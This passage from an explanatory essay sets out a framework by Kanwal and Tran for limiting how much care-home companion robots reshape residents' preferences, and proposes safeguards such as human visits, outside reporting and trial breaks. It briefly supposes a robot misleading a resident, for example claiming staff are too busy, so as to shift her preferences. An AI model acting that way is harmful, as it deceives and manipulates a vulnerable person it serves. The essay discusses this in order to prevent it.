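| Inner coherence | Limit conflict between momentary wants and longer-term goals and values | Do not keep her talking when she had meant to ring a friend |
| Reflective endorsement | Limit how much the person, looking back, wishes things had gone differently | Ask her after six months whether she would choose the same again |
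| Bounded influence | Limit how far preferences move from what they would have been under a baseline | Compare her with residents who have no companion robot |
| Epistemic integrity | Do not increase factual errors that shape preferences | Never suggest that staff are too busy to come when they are free |
| Empowerment under uncertainty | When it is unclear what the person wants, protect future options | Do not let her robot use become a reason to end her visits |

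The constraints have to be applied together. Kanwal and Tran assess reflective endorsement by the preferences a person has at the end, so a resident who had come to value help over contact would approve of outcome C. If the robot had changed her preferences by misleading her, that approval would prove little, but the deception might still violate the rule on factual errors.

Bounded influence is the most distinctive of the five, and the resident's case shows how it might work. Before the robot comes, her standard gives contact a weight of 2 and help a weight of 1. Afterwards, the weights are reversed. Each has moved by 1, so her standard has shifted by 2 points on one of the measures Kanwal and Tran suggest. If it would have stayed the same without the robot, both points count as the robot's influence. But if the loss of visits alone would have moved both weights to 1.5, her standard is only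 1 point from that baseline, and the robot's influence is half as large.

The choice of baseline therefore affects how much influence the robot appears to have. Kanwal and Tran say that a suitable baseline depends on the setting. For an AI tutor, it might be a human teacher. For a companion robot, a home could compare the resident with someone who spends the same hours with a human visitor. They also accept that doing nothing is a poor baseline if a person's preferences are already becoming harmful, for instance because of addiction.

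Their formula for total influence adds up the distance from the baseline at every step. With monthly steps, a change of 2 points counts as 4 if it lasts two months and 24 if it lasts a year. The total for a resident who permanently lost her fear of asking for help would eventually exceed any fixed limit, even if she and everybody around her were delighted. Developers would have to allow for changes that people go on endorsing, which means judging changes by something other than their size.

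Kanwal and Tran describe their mathematics as a sketch and leave others to set the limits, which they say involves moral judgement. Under their proposal, developers would have to decide which changes are good before releasing a system, instead of accepting whatever changes earn high ratings. They also argue for stricter requirements on systems with more influence, which suggests regulating a companion robot more closely than a bed sensor.

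### What a care robot would do

None of these ideas yields a formula that a manufacturer could install, but several support the same practical measures. The measures apply these ideas to care homes, and a robot can't carry out any of them without some cooperation from the home.

Keeping human visits available follows most directly from the capability standard and the rule about protecting options. The robot could offer to call a person whenever the resident seems to want company, and record each time nobody was free. That record would show whether a resident is alone with her robot by choice or because she has no alternative. The home would have to reserve some staff time for residents who change their minds, since the robot cannot provide the staff.

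A good assistant does not assume that an old answer still holds. Every three months, someone could ask the resident, in the same words each time, how much contact and how much help she wants, then show her what she said before and ask why if her answer has changed. A person, not the robot, should ask, because she may not want to criticise the robot directly and its wording could affect her answer.

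**She could try a fortnight without the robot.** An informed preference requires experience of the alternatives, and by July she may barely remember her evenings without a robot. The break would remind her of them, but it should come with regular visits, or she would only learn that the robot is better than nothing.

The robot could report to someone other than its maker, because a company that earns money from use has a reason to choose a generous limit on influence and a flattering baseline. It could send a summary to a health professional, an inspector or a relative whom the resident has chosen. The summary might include her hours of use, her unmet requests for company and the dates of software updates, so that a sudden change in her habits could be traced to a change in the robot. She should decide how much of this others can see. People in the Chiba survey were much more willing to share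 such data with healthcare professionals than with robotics companies.

These measures give a reason to begin with outcome A, though they would not decide between A and C. A resident who has plenty of company and comes to prefer more help from the robot can have it the next day. If she begins with C and later wants people back, the carer who used to visit may have left and her friends may have found someone else to sit with at lunch. Another resident could use the time reserved for her visits, so the home cannot keep them open indefinitely if she never wants them. If she still chooses C after a fair trial and several conversations, the home would have good grounds to reduce her visits, provided she can ask for them again.
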